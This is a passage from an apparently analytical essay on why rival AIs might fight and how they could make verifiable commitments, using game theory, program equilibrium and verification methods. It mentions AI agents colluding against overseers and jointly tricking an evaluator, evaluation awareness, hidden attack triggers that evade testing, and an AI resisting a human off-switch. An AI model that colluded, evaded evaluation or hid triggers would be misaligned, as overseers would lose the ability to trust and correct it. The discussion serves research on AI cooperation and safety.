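*A Commitment Folk Theorem* (Kalai et al., 2010) avoids this by letting each device respond to the other side's device rather than to the other side's action. It proves that for any two-player game, a single set of simple devices can support every feasible outcome that gives both players at least their minimum. The commitments are voluntary, because each player can still play the original game without a device. The theorem is the counterpart, for sides with no secrets, of DiGiovanni and Clifton's theorem on conditional disclosure.

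In the surprise-attack game, each side's minimum is 0.40, which it can always get by attacking. If the two sides can also choose how to divide the good, devices can support any peaceful division that gives A between 0.40 and 0.60. Without devices, no division could keep the peace. In this case, readable commitments restore the whole bargaining range that the first-strike advantage had removed.

But the theorem doesn't determine which outcome the two sides will reach. Mutual attack is still an equilibrium, because if B's device attacks whatever A does, A can do no better than attack too. Some of the other equilibria are unequal, so binding commitments can support extortion as well as peace. For example, A could submit a device that launches a surprise attack with 29% probability if B's device waits, and fights for certain if it doesn't. B would get just over 0.40 by waiting and 0.40 by refusing,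 so it would wait, and A would get about 0.54.

### Proofs that a computer has checked

Arguments about programs that reason about each other are easy to get wrong, and Critch and colleagues listed the properties their formal system needed but left its details open. Duclaux and colleagues specified such a system in full and wrote the theory in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. The code is about 159,000 lines long and took about two months to produce. The researchers designed the definitions and theorems, and AI agents built on Anthropic's Claude models wrote most of the code. The proofs use no axioms beyond Lean's own three.

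Critch and colleagues had left open what happens when a proof-seeking program meets the trusting one, which waits unless it finds proof of an attack. Duclaux and colleagues settle this with a theorem. They built their formal system so that swapping "wait" and "attack" turns any valid proof into another valid proof of equal length. The same swap turns each of these two programs into the other, so they must take opposite actions when they meet. The proof-seeking program never waits for an attacker, so it must be the one that attacks. In the surprise-attack game, it would get 0.64 and the trusting program 0.16, no matter how long the proofs they could search.

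They also refute an answer that Critch and colleagues had labelled easy. Critch and colleagues considered a program that attacks if it can prove the statement "if I wait, the other side will attack," and concluded that it would wait when facing an opponent that never attacks. But if the statement had a proof, the program would attack, and the statement would be true because its "if" part would be false. Since this reasoning can itself be proved, Löb's theorem implies that the statement has a proof. The program therefore attacks a harmless opponent, even if an engineer built it as a safeguard against betrayal.

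Some pairings remain unsolved. In these, one program has to prove, within its own limit on proof length, that another program's search will fail. Whether it can do this depends on an open problem in logic about how long such proofs have to be.

### When programs can see only part of each other

Duclaux and colleagues also studied partial access, where each program has only a belief about its opponent. A program then cooperates if it is at least α sure that the opponent is one it would cooperate with, where α is called the level of caution. Transparency, t, is the fraction of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity that the available information removes. It runs from 0, where the programs learn nothing, to 1, where each knows exactly which opponent it faces.

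They tested eight programs in a Prisoner's Dilemma and found a sharp threshold in transparency (t). With α = 0.8, every equilibrium was mutual defection at t = 0.47. At t = 0.48 a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared, and every simulated population in which successful programs spread reached it. With α = 0.5, the transparency needed for cooperation was only 0.14 if the information concerned the programs' behaviour, and 0.07 if it concerned their code. With α = 1, the programs cooperated only under full transparency.

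Two of the 28 pairings of different programs depended on the unsolved problem in logic, so the researchers had to assume an answer. Under the opposite assumption, high transparency still led to cooperation, but there was no single threshold. The figures also depend on the payoffs. In the researchers' game, mutual cooperation was worth 2 more than mutual defection, and defecting alone was worth only 1 more than mutual cooperation. In the surprise-attack game, peace is worth 0.10 more than war and attacking alone is worth 0.14 more than peace, so the thresholds may well be higher.

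The paper's main concern is that AIs able to cooperate this way might collude against the people who oversee them. Its theorems apply equally to AIs trying to avoid a war, and two of them show limits to how much transparency helps. The first shows that any equilibrium of the original game in which each player picks one action for certain remains an equilibrium at every level of transparency. Mutual attack therefore remains possible even between programs that can read each other completely.

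The second theorem concerns what Duclaux and colleagues call undetectable deviations. A player has these if it can always replace its program with one that acts differently but looks the same to the opponent. If both players can do this, programs that read each other can support only outcomes that were already equilibria without them. In the surprise-attack game, the only such outcome is war. A program that passed all of B's tests but attacked in the one situation B had not tested would be an undetectable deviation. B therefore has to know the part of A's program that determines whether A will attack, however much it knows about the rest.

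### Binding a stronger successor

Averting a preventive war requires more of these programs than averting a surprise attack. In the earlier example, A's chance of winning is 0.4 now and will be 0.7 from the next period on. The stream of benefits is worth 100, and B can get 48 by attacking now. To prevent that with a constant share, A must give B at least 0.48 in every period, including after A becomes strong. Even if A gave B the whole good in the first period, it would still have to give B about 0.475 in each later one.

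Suppose each side submits one program now, covering all future periods, and can never replace it. B's program reads A's and attacks at once unless A's program will keep paying. A then gets 52 if its program keeps paying and 32 if it does not, so A submits a program that keeps paying. This removes the cause of the war, by the same reasoning as in the surprise-attack game.

The difficulty is the assumption that an owner can never replace its program. In the surprise-attack game, the programs run only once, and an owner who submits a different one gets 0.40 instead of 0.50. In the preventive case, A has a reason to replace its program as soon as it has grown strong, because paying B leaves A with 52 and fighting would give it 56. B's program could not deter A by detecting the change and attacking, because A now prefers war to paying.

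B's program can still reduce A's incentive to break the agreement. If B were free to choose once A was strong, it would accept almost any offer above the 24 it could then expect from war, so A could gain up to 24 by breaking the agreement and demanding new terms. If B's program is bound to fight whenever A gives B less than 0.48, A can gain only 4. Whatever holds A to its program must therefore impose a loss of more than 4 for a breach if B is bound to fight, and more than 24 if B is not.

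B also has to be sure, before A grows strong, that A has no way around the program. A might retrain itself, build a second AI that the program doesn't control, or have a human owner who can override it. If B can't tell today whether A has one of these options, B's program can't make its response depend on it. The theorem on undetectable deviations covers games played once, but its logic also applies here. B would have to treat A's program as an ordinary promise, and would attack. In the "value handshake" that Clifton describes, two AIs jointly build a successor to carry out their treaty. This would avoid the problem if both sides handed all their power to the successor, because there would be no stronger A left to bind.

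## Stakes that cannot be divided

So far A and B could split the disputed good in any proportion, but a throne or a holy site may have to go entirely to one side. If p = 0.6 and d = 0.2, each side would rather fight than go without, because war is worth 0.48 to A and 0.32 to B. The bargaining range for A's share still runs from 0.48 to 0.68, but that share can only be 0 or 1. Indivisible stakes were the third of Fearon's candidate explanations for war, and the one he found least convincing.

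### Payments, linked issues and turns

Fearon pointed out that states usually negotiate over complicated matters that allow many settlements. If one item cannot be divided, a government can add money or a concession on another issue. Princes often bought, sold and partitioned land before the age of nationalism. The United States bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia, and in 1898 President McKinley looked into buying Cuba from Spain to avoid a war over it.

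Even when a good cannot be divided, payments can divide its value in any proportion. Suppose A takes the whole good and pays B 40% of what it yields in each period, as long as B does not attack. A then gets 60% of the value and B gets 40%, and neither would gain by fighting instead.

Taking turns can work in a similar way. Suppose the good yields 1 per period, the discount factor is again 0.99, and A holds the good for three periods, then B for two, and so on. When B has just handed the good over, its future turns are worth about 39 to it, while war is worth 32. When A has just handed it over, its future turns are worth about 59 and war is worth 48. Turns could last as long as 39 periods for A and 26 for B before B would rather fight than wait. But if holding the good makes the holder stronger, as a throne might, the holder may refuse to give it up.

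Fearon admitted that states often find such compromises impossible. The Franco-Prussian War grew out of a dispute over which prince should take the Spanish throne. Probably nobody proposed that the two candidates reign in alternate years, and Fearon thought the idea would have broken too many conventions to work domestically. Nationalism has also made it harder for leaders to trade territory. He concluded that the obstacle usually lies outside the stake itself, often in domestic politics.

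### A lottery with the odds of war

If an issue really has only two outcomes, the sides can draw lots. Fearon gives the example of Mafia bosses, who apparently avoided internal wars by using lotteries to share out construction contracts among families.

Powell turned this suggestion into a general argument. War over an indivisible good is already a lottery, in which A wins with probability p and the fighting destroys a fraction d of the prize. The two sides could instead draw lots with the same odds and destroy nothing. If the prize is worth 1, this raises each side's expected payoff from its chance of winning times 1 − d to its chance of winning, so both prefer drawing lots as long as war destroys anything.

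| How A and B settle the dispute | Value to A | Value to B |
|---|---|---|
| War | 0.48 | 0.32 |
| Lottery, if the loser accepts the result | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Lottery, if the loser always fights | 0.48 | 0.32 |

Whichever side loses the draw has nothing, but could still go to war and get 0.48 if it is A or 0.32 if it is B. Both sides know this beforehand, so the lottery is worth no more than war unless something binds the loser to the result. Powell compares the lottery to arbitration, which saves two companies the expense of a trial only if the losing company cannot go to court anyway.

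An agreement to split a divisible good doesn't have this weakness. If A holds a share of 0.6, it has no reason to fight a war worth 0.48 to it, so the agreement is self-enforcing as long as the balance of power stays the same. Indivisibility removes that protection, so it creates a commitment problem even when neither side is growing stronger. Powell therefore counts two rationalist explanations of war, information and commitment problems, instead of three. Powell's later handbook chapter, *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict*, lists the same two.

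The loser of the draw might accept the result without being bound to it if war were costly enough. In Fearon's version of the model, each side bears its own cost of war whether it wins or loses. The loser of the draw will keep the peace if that cost is greater than the value of the stake multiplied by its chance of winning the war.

### Holy places and homelands

Several scholars think indivisibility matters more than Fearon and Powell allow. Ron Hassner argues that believers often see sacred places as inherently indivisible, and that disputed territory seems more indivisible the longer the dispute lasts. Stacie Goddard's *Uncommon Ground* (2006) traces the problem to how negotiators justify their claims. They choose justifications to win support, but some of these make it impossible for them to recognise the other side's claim as legitimate, so the two sides end up with demands that cannot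 both be met. Her case is Ulster, where she thinks this result came from how politicians competed for support over Irish self-rule and was not inevitable.

In *Indivisible Territory and Ethnic War*, Toft (2001) predicts that negotiations will fail when an ethnic minority demands sovereignty over the land it occupies and the state regards that land as indivisible. She expects war to be less likely if only one of these conditions holds. Toft tests the theory on Moscow's dealings with Tatarstan, which ended in a treaty, and with Chechnya, which ended in war. She has also argued that something people have come to regard as indivisible may be as hard to divide as something naturally indivisible, such as the baby in the judgment of Solomon.

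These accounts help explain why negotiators refuse to split territory. Powell replies that they don't explain why the two sides fight over it instead of drawing lots. His reply is sound if each side cares only about who ends up with the stake, but people may also care about how they lose it. A government might keep its followers' respect after losing a holy city in battle, but it would look like a traitor to the faith if it lost the city in a lottery. In the worked case, if taking part in a draw lowered A's payoff by more than 0.12 in this way, or B's by more than 0.08, that side would prefer war. So Powell's argument seems weakest for sacred stakes.

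Even sacred land, however, may be more negotiable than it sounds. In *Why Sacred Lands Are Not Indivisible*, Sosis distinguishes it from shrines and holy objects, which have definite boundaries. People usually think of a sacred land in the abstract, so the idea can stay whole while the territory changes hands. Israeli governments after 1972 consistently proclaimed Gaza eternally united with Israel, yet Israel transferred Gaza's governance to the Palestine Liberation Organization in 1993 and dismantled Israeli settlements there in 2005. Sosis also cites research by Ginges and colleagues in which symbolic concessions with little economic value, such as apologies, mattered considerably to the parties to a conflict.

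### Lotteries and simulated wars between AIs

Two AIs could hold a draw that neither could rig, using standard cryptography:

1. Each side picks a digit from 0 to 9 at random and sends the other an encrypted version that fixes the digit without revealing it.
2. Both then reveal their digits. A side that refuses to do so loses.
3. They add the digits and keep only the last digit of the sum. A wins if it is between 0 and 5, and B wins if it is between 6 and 9.

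This gives A its 0.6, and neither side can change the odds if the other chose at random. The draw does not make the loser comply. That would require A and B to have programs that control their weapons and that neither owner can replace, as in the case of a rising power.

They would also have to agree on the odds. Powell assumes they do, since he sets private information aside. But if both are optimistic and each expects to win with probability 0.65, no lottery with fixed odds can satisfy both, just as no division can.

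A and B could simulate the war instead of fighting it. They would agree on a simulator, enter their forces and plans, and bind themselves to accept the result of a single run. Each expects to win the simulation with a probability of 0.65 and nothing is destroyed, so each values it at 0.65 and prefers it to fighting. They don't need to agree on who would win, only that the simulator is reasonably fair. If war would destroy a fifth of the good (d = 0.2), a side still prefers a simulator biased against it as long as it thinks the bias takes away less than a fifth of its chance of winning. If war would destroy only 2% of the good, the bias would have to take away less than 2% of that chance.

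If they trusted no simulator, they could fight a real war over 1% of their territory and let the winner take everything. If they lost a fifth of that 1% in the fighting, they would lose 0.2% of the total. But the side that won a small war might not be the side that would win a large one.

Unlike a coin toss, a simulation also gives the loser a reason to accept defeat. If A loses a coin toss, it still has a 60% chance of winning a real war. Suppose instead that a simulator would pick the real winner 95% of the time, whichever side that was. If A loses the simulation, it should put its chance of winning a real war at about 7%, so fighting is worth about 0.06 to it instead of 0.48. A much weaker penalty would then be enough to keep A to the agreement. This advantage shrinks if the outcome of a war depends mostly on luck that no simulator can predict.

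One objection is that if the two sides know too little about each other to agree on a settlement, they may also know too little to agree on a procedure. For example, in the strong-or-weak case, where A's chance of winning is either 0.8 or 0.4, an accurate simulation would leave B with 0.48 on average. B gets 0.524 by making its low offer and risking war, so it would refuse the simulation.

B might agree if the simulation favoured it slightly. If a simulated victory for A counted only nine times in ten, A would get 0.72 if strong and 0.36 if weak, and B would average 0.532. B would then do better than under the low offer, and so would A, whether strong or weak. But B can work out a handicap that A would accept only because it knows how much A would lose from war. If A kept that secret too, B might demand too large a handicap, and A would fight. A strong A might also refuse to enter its plans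 into a simulator if they exposed a weak point. The objection doesn't rule out simulated wars, but A and B would still need a safe way to disclose information.

### A successor that serves both

A and B could also build a third agent to control the stake for both of them. They would then have to decide how much weight the agent gives each side's interests.

Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, looked for efficient policies, meaning that no other policy would be better for one side without being worse for the other. If A and B have the same beliefs, a theorem of Harsanyi's implies that the agent should maximise a weighted sum of their utilities, w<sub>A</sub>U<sub>A</sub> + w<sub>B</sub>U<sub>B</sub>, with fixed weights. Critch proved that fixed weights can be inefficient if the two sides disagree about what the agent will observe.

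*Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) illustrates the result with a robot that will divide a cake between Alice and Bob. Each values half the cake at 20 and all of it at 30. Neither cares about its colour, but Alice is 90% sure it will be red and Bob is 90% sure it will be green. If the robot always cuts the cake in half, each gets 20. Both would rather bet on the colour, with Alice getting the whole cake if it is red and Bob getting it if it is green, because each then expects 0.9 × 30 = 27.

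An efficient agent settles such bets by changing its weights. After it has made a series of observations o, its weight on A's interests is proportional to

w<sub>A</sub> × P<sub>A</sub>(o),

where P<sub>A</sub>(o) is the probability that A's original beliefs gave to those observations, given what the agent had done. The same rule applies to B. The agent uses A's beliefs to judge what would be good for A, and B's beliefs to judge what would be good for B. If Alice and Bob start with equal weights and the cake is red, the weights become 0.9 and 0.1. Giving Alice everything then scores 0.9 × 30 = 27, while cutting the cake in half scores 20, so the robot gives it all to Alice.

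The proof uses an imaginary coin that lands on A's side with probability w<sub>A</sub>. If it does, the world works as A believes and only A's goals count. Otherwise, the same holds for B. An efficient policy for the two sides is the best policy for a single agent that doesn't know how the coin landed. Each observation is evidence about the coin, so the agent updates its probabilities by Bayes' rule, and these probabilities are the weights. If the two sides have the same beliefs, no observation favours either side, and the weights stay fixed as in Harsanyi's theorem.

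The weights can change quickly. If A and B start with equal weights, and A gave each of ten observations a probability of 0.6 while B gave it 0.4, B's weight falls from 50% to less than 2%. B accepted this arrangement because it expected to win the bets, but once it has lost them, it is in the same position as the loser of a lottery. Critch and Russell note that such contracts work only if the parties will still uphold them after the bets are settled. The agent could ignore B's regrets if it held all the weapons, but not if A and B could still switch it off or attack it.

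Critch lists other unsolved problems. A policy that serves A and ignores B counts as efficient, so the theorem doesn't ensure that both sides get more than they could by acting alone. A side might exaggerate how well it could do alone, or misreport its beliefs, to gain more weight in the policy. The theorem also assumes that each side knows the other's beliefs and still disagrees. If B had seen evidence that A had not, A might do better to give up some weight in exchange for that information.

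These bets still make joint ownership more attractive. Critch and Russell hope this would help persuade rival nations to share a powerful AI instead of racing to build separate ones with little time to make them safe.

### Stakes that AIs might refuse to share

AIs could probably easily divide many of the things they dispute. They can share computing power by the second, for example, and trade it for other things. Control over a powerful successor's goals is harder to divide, because each side might want to set those goals alone.

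A successor can give A's goals a weight of 0.6 and B's a weight of 0.4, so control over its goals is divisible in principle. But some goals don't combine well. Suppose a successor with mixed goals would be worth only 0.3 to each side, because each side's plan would spoil the other's. Both would rather fight, since even B can expect 0.32 from war. Both would do better than war with a lottery for sole control. Critch's model allows this, because the agent can pick a policy at random at the start and follow it from then on. If both sides have already handed over their forces, the loser cannot contest the result.

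A lottery for the stake would fail if an AI's goals or its owner's instructions forbade it to risk losing the stake, much as a religious government might refuse to gamble for a holy city. Humans and an AI might reach a similar deadlock over an off-switch. An AI willing to draw lots would still need to be sure that its rival had no hidden copy of itself or weapons that would let it keep fighting after it lost.

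## What one AI can verify about another

Programs that wait for each other, sealed boxes for copies and binding draws all assume that one AI can check what another will do. The check does not have to be perfect. In the surprise-attack game, A gets 0.50 if both sides wait, 0.40 if both attack, and 0.64 if it attacks while B waits. Suppose B inspects A's program, spots a treacherous one with probability r, and attacks when it does. Treachery then earns A an average of

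0.64(1 − r) + 0.40r,

which is no more than 0.50 once r reaches about 0.58. B could miss four cheats in ten and still deter A, as long as A could not find a way of cheating that B was worse at spotting.

### Reading short programs

In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) tested whether language models can predict a program's behavior from its code. They took 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma from a public library and asked models to predict whether each one would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. They then ran each strategy to find the right answer.

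Names and comments in the code could have given the answer away, so the researchers made two altered versions. They deleted the comments and gave the strategies meaningless names in a "masked" version, and scrambled every name in the code in an "obfuscated" version. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini (since superseded), was right 88.0% of the time on masked code and 84.2% on obfuscated code. Models did worse on strategies that involve chance.

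An error rate of 12% would be serious if weapons depended on these judgements. Suppose each side has a program that waits if it judges the other side's program to be peaceful, and each judgement is wrong 12% of the time, independently of the other. A earns about 0.48 on average by following this rule and 0.43 by always attacking, so it still has a reason to submit the peaceful program. But both programs would judge correctly only 77% of the time, and the other 23% of encounters would include a mistaken attack. Newer models probably make fewer errors, but the test was fairly easy because it covered only behaviour towards an opponent that never provokes anyone.

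In another experiment by Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, agents built on the model Kimi K2 wrote programs that played against each other. Each pair played ten matches, and before each new match an agent could read the program its opponent had used in the previous one. Selfish agents tried only to maximise their score. Cooperative agents also tried to maximise their score, but without deceiving or exploiting anyone. Deceptive agents were instructed to mislead the opponent where it would help, including through how they wrote their code.

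All three types scored best when paired with cooperative agents. Selfish and deceptive agents exploited cooperative ones only moderately, and deceptive agents did not do much better than their opponents. In a simulated population where higher-scoring types spread, readable code allowed cooperation but did not guarantee it. The population could settle on either cooperative or deceptive agents in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, while selfish agents took over completely in a game about collecting coins on a grid.

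The programs also analysed the opponent's code most in the first match. After that, the agents mainly adjusted to how the opponent had played. Two powers deciding whether to launch a surprise attack would have no earlier matches to learn from.

Duclaux and colleagues got more encouraging results in experiments with eight hand-written programs. When the programs could read each other completely, every simulated population ended in full cooperation. Every fully cooperative equilibrium included the proof-seeking program, which cooperates only once it can prove that the other program will. When the programs had less information about each other, the proof-seeking program lost its protection against exploitation. It could still prove how each opponent it accounted for would act, but its actual opponent might not be one of them.

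Programs found it much harder to read each other's code before language models. Glass describes a 2013 tournament in which programs received each other's source code and played the Prisoner's Dilemma. The top three of the 21 entries ignored the code and chose at random. Luck helped them, since each pair played only once. When a reader reran the tournament 100 times, those three programs came third, sixth and seventh on average. The two programs that did best on average had cooperated with at most three opponents in the original tournament, so the reruns did not show that reading code had led to much cooperation.

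### Reading strategies written in prose

Glass's own experiment replaces code with plain language. One player, the dictator, either splits a sum equally with the recipient or keeps all of it. Each player's strategy is a short document that both can see, and the dictator's decision may depend on the recipient's document. Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, read both documents and worked out what the dictator's strategy implied. Nine strategies played each other and themselves, for 81 decisions.

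The winning strategy, Mirror, shares with anyone who would share with it. The strategy that always takes came last, and the one that always shares came second to last. Two newer models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, judged the same pairs and agreed with the original decisions 97.5% and 96.3% of the time, respectively. AI readers can therefore mostly agree on what a short, clear document commits its author to. In eight cases, Claude Fable 5's safety filters mistook a harmless strategy for a cybersecurity threat, and another model had to judge those cases.

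Accurate reading did not always lead to cooperation. The strategy Cooperation coalition punishes players who are generous to exploiters, while Chivalry treats every player as that player would treat someone who always shares. Both share with ordinary cooperators and punish exploiters. But Cooperation coalition takes from unconditional sharers, whom Chivalry protects, so the two take from each other even though neither has misunderstood the other. Glass suggests that a failed first contact between civilisations might look more like this than like a predator meeting its prey.

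In this game, the document is the strategy, so nobody can publish one document and follow another.

### Knowing only that a rival is similar

An AI might cooperate without reading its rival's program if it knew that they both make decisions the same way. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) tested this by telling nine language models how similar they were to the other player in a Prisoner's Dilemma, on a scale from 0% to 100%. Six of the models always defected at 0%, reached full cooperation at scores between 60% and 80%, and always cooperated at 100%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at a score of 80%, but never at higher scores.

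The models that cooperated often reasoned that a similar player would probably make the same choice as they did. Kundu and colleagues turn this into a formal rule, in which b is the probability that the other player would switch strategy if you did. In the surprise-attack game, an A that considers switching from waiting to attacking then expects

0.64(1 − b) + 0.40b.

This is the formula for catching a cheat, with b in place of r, so mutual waiting is stable once b is at least 0.58. Mutual attack is also stable until b exceeds about 0.71. The reasoning is controversial because A's choice does not cause B's. Some models, including GPT-5.4 mini, defected because they treated the other player as a separate decision-maker.

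Similarity would be a dangerous basis for trust if a rival could fake it. Kundu and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 responded even to similarity scores that were random noise. Three models cooperated when told only that a score existed but was not available. Models that read another model's reasoning consistently rated it as very similar to their own. A treacherous B could exploit any of these tendencies and collect 0.64.

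### What B has to establish

In these experiments, the researchers guaranteed that the program or document on display was the one that played. Two rival powers would have no such referee. B would have to establish four things about A:

- The program that A has shown is the one that controls its weapons.
- The program will behave as A has promised.
- A will not change it, replace it or find a way around it.
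- It binds everyone who can act for A, including humans and other AIs.

A cheat will use the method that is least likely to be caught. If B would catch 99% of false copies but only 30% of secret replacements, A will choose a secret replacement, and B's 30% chance of catching it is well below the 58% that B needs.

### Is this the program that is running?

B can identify a file by computing its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters even one weight. *From Cloud-Native to Trust-Native* (2025) proposes that AI agents publish signed statements of the rules they follow and record the hash of each statement on a blockchain, a shared ledger that no single party can rewrite. The agents would also sign logs of their inputs and actions. If A later produced a different set of rules, everyone could see the change.

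Matching hashes show that two files are the same, but not which file a distant computer is using. Some processors can provide evidence of this by signing a report of the software they have loaded, using a secret key that the manufacturer built into the chip. B then has to trust the manufacturer and believe that A has not extracted the key. B could also ask the running system and its own copy the same questions and compare the answers. But A might use the peaceful program only to answer B's questions and a different one to control the missiles.

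The hardest thing to verify is that something does not exist. B can confirm that a particular computer runs a particular program, but it also needs to know that no other computer can launch an attack, which would require inspecting A's buildings, cables and power supplies as well as its code. Human arms inspectors have the same difficulty with hidden weapons, and a copy of an AI is much easier to hide than a missile.

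### Will it do what A has promised?

If the program is short, B can read it, test it or prove how it will act. Large neural networks are much harder to check. Duclaux and colleagues write that much work remains to bridge the gap between their toy programs and such networks. They expect help from mechanistic interpretability, the study of a model's internal computations, which might identify the features that let other agents predict its behavior.

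B would be using such tools on a rival's model, which the rival might have trained to mislead them. A model that looked peaceful under inspection could therefore still be dangerous.

*Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios*, an essay on how AIs might make believable promises, explains why greater intelligence may not solve this problem. Humans share an evolutionary history and have adapted to living in groups, which helps them judge each other's honesty. AIs trained in different ways by different developers might understand each other less well than humans do. The essay gives the example that scientists still cannot predict most of a nematode worm's behaviour from a map of its 302 neurons. A commenter objected that the map shows the connections between neurons but not their strengths. B, by contrast, would have all of A's weights and could run A's network.

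Running the network lets B test it, which is much easier than understanding it. But a program can pass every test and still attack in a situation that B did not test. As Duclaux and colleagues point out, tests deter cheating only if the program cannot distinguish them from real situations. Researchers call a model's ability to notice that it is being tested "evaluation awareness". A could also give its program a secret trigger. If the program attacked on one input in a billion, a million random tests would miss the trigger 99.9% of the time.

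B may not need to know everything about A, though. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for AI agents that deal with other organisations, recommends cryptographic methods that can certify a single claim. For example, an agent could prove that it has enough money for a purchase without revealing its bank balance. Similar methods might let A prove a fact about its forces without exposing a weak point. This works well for precise facts, such as a number in an account, but it is much harder to define precisely what it would mean for a network not to betray B.

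### Will the promise last?

*Conditional Recall* (2025) notes that commitments based on inspecting code become unreliable if the owner can modify the code afterwards. A record on a blockchain can reveal a modification, but only after it has happened. That may be soon enough for a trade agreement, where the victim can stop trading with the cheat. In the surprise-attack game it may be too late, because B might not discover the change until the attack has begun.

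A could also prepare its betrayal before the inspection. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* warns that even if an AI rebuilt itself to be completely readable, others would need substantial resources to check that it had not already changed something in its surroundings, such as by setting up a second system to attack later without further orders. The readable AI could then honestly report that it had no plans to attack.

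Restricting what A can do is an alternative to predicting what it will choose. Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, describe a system that works like this:

1. The parties agree on conditions that must always hold.
2. When an agent wants to carry out an operation, it submits a proof that the operation will respect those conditions.
3. A gatekeeper program called the Airlock checks the proof and controls access to the operation.

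The agent can change its strategy whenever it likes, and nobody needs to inspect or trust it. Ciliberto and colleagues prove that the conditions always hold while the system runs, even if the agent is hostile. They developed the system for AI agents that buy services and delegate work, but it could in principle guard weapons too. For example, the condition might be that A's missiles stay in their silos unless B has attacked. B would then have to understand the Airlock, which is far simpler than A's mind.

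The guarantee covers only operations that pass through the Airlock. A could build new missiles elsewhere, or feed the system a false report that B had attacked. But the Airlock could still be useful even if A could get around it. In the earlier example of a rising power, where the whole stream of benefits is worth 100, a strong A gains only 4 by breaking its agreement if B is bound to fight. If building a second arsenal would cost more than that, A would do better to keep the agreement.

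### Does it bind everyone who acts for A?

Even if a program is exactly what A says it is, it may not represent A as a whole, because the organisation may contain other agents and humans may be able to overrule them all. In Shen and colleagues' experiment with office tasks, teams of AIs followed ethical guidelines less well than single agents did, which suggests that testing the members one at a time is not enough.

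Agents may also help each other pass inspection. Duclaux and colleagues cite reports on incidents in 2026 involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In these incidents, AI agents worked together to trick an evaluator, and some ended their own runs to get information for others. An inspector who assumed each copy would act in its own interest would not have expected this.

Checking every agent makes false alarms more likely. If B wrongly flags a harmless agent 5% of the time, inspecting ten harmless agents will produce at least one false alarm about 40% of the time. B could require stronger evidence, but it would then miss more real threats.

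Human control makes an AI's promises harder to rely on. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends that humans approve any irreversible or high-value transaction before an agent commits to it, and that high-value agreements have cancellation periods so that people can undo a deal if someone has exploited their agent. These protections are sensible for the agent's owners, but if A's owners can cancel a peace agreement within a day, B does not have a binding agreement until the day is over. B would also have to judge the intentions of A's owners, whom it cannot copy or simulate.

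The same framework recommends binding mechanisms such as smart contracts, which are programs that carry out an agreement automatically. An organisation can use binding mechanisms for some decisions and leave others open to human correction, but it has to choose between them for each decision, because its AI can promise less on its humans' behalf when they keep more freedom to correct a mistake.

### Other ways to make a promise believable

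*Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* compares several ways AIs could make commitments. It looks for methods that would work for many kinds of promise, would not depend on one particular AI design, and would enable cooperation worth more than the resources they use. None of the methods it compares clearly meets all three criteria.

| Approach | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
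| Transparent design | AIs rebuild themselves so that others can follow their reasoning | The new design may be less capable, and the AI may have prepared a betrayal beforehand |
| Shared arbitrator | Several AIs build a far more powerful system to judge whether each intends to keep its word | It may need enormous computing power |
| Chains of trust | Two AIs that cannot read each other rely on a third that both understand | It depends on which AIs happen to understand each other |
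| Automatic devices | A simple mechanism responds to events in a fixed way | It is inflexible and may misfire |
| Delegates | An AI hands the decision to an agent with different goals | The delegate may be just as hard to read |
| Reputation | An AI that breaks its word loses future partners | It fails if one betrayal can eliminate the victim |

A and B would gain from building an arbitrator only if it used up less than war would destroy. In the surprise-attack game, peace raises their combined payoff from 0.80 to 1, so they could spend up to a fifth of the stake on an arbitrator. If war destroyed only 2% of the stake, they could spend no more than 2%. A commenter on the essay asked whether building such a powerful system would amount to creating a single ruler. The arbitrator is supposed to have no goals of its own, but A and B would have to verify that about a system much more capable than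 either of them.

Reputation depends on a stable identity. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* points out that an agent with a bad record could otherwise return under a new name. Even an AI with a clean record may have kept its word only while the stakes were low. The essay predicts that most agents will behave honestly in small matters whatever they plan to do in large ones. A second commenter replied that if everyone knew this, small acts of honesty would earn less trust, so dishonest agents would have less reason to perform them, and those acts would become informative again.

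The essay also suggests that many of these methods work better for promises than for threats. B has a reason to help verify A's promise of peace, because B benefits from being able to believe it, but has no such reason to help A prove that a threat is serious. Simple automatic devices are an exception, since B can often see what they will do without help from A.

### Three reasons verification may come too late

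Clifton gives three reasons why AIs might fight even if verification is possible in principle.

One obstacle to transparency is competition in the early stages, when an AI that stopped to make itself more transparent could fall behind a rival that did not. Suppose A and B are evenly matched in the surprise-attack game, so a war now is worth 0.40 to A. If A's chance of winning fell from 0.5 to 0.3 while it redesigned itself, A could then expect a peaceful share of between 0.24 and 0.44. It would gain from the redesign only if B agreed to a share above 0.40. If the two sides split the saving from peace equally, A would be worse off redesigning itself if its chance of winning fell below 0.375.

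A and B could avoid this by redesigning themselves at the same time, so that neither fell behind. But each would want to check that the other was really doing the work, and neither would be transparent yet. They might manage it by taking many steps, each too small to make cheating worthwhile. The prospect of cooperation also gives AIs a motive to become transparent. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* therefore describes a possible sequence in which early AIs are bad at making commitments, despite being superhuman in other ways, and their successors are much better at it.

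Clifton's second reason is that early AIs may be able to start a destructive conflict before they can examine a rival's workings, design a complete successor or anticipate their own future disputes. They would then be little better than humans at solving information and commitment problems. Events in 2026 partly support this worry. AI agents took part in the hacking incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face when the proofs of Duclaux and colleagues still covered only toy programs.

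However, AI agents wrote most of the code for those proofs, so AIs are also getting better at some kinds of verification. So far this helps mainly with short, precisely defined programs, and B would need to extend it to large networks. AIs may not need to wait for that if they can put short programs in charge of their most dangerous weapons.

The third reason is a limit on computation that might remain however capable AIs become. Clifton gives the example of two complex civilisations meeting in the far future. Each could learn how willing the other was to fight only by running simulations that need a lot of computation, and might be unable to tell whether the other had revealed its real private information. More intelligence might not help, because the civilisation being inspected would also be growing more complex.

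### Committing to one fixed network

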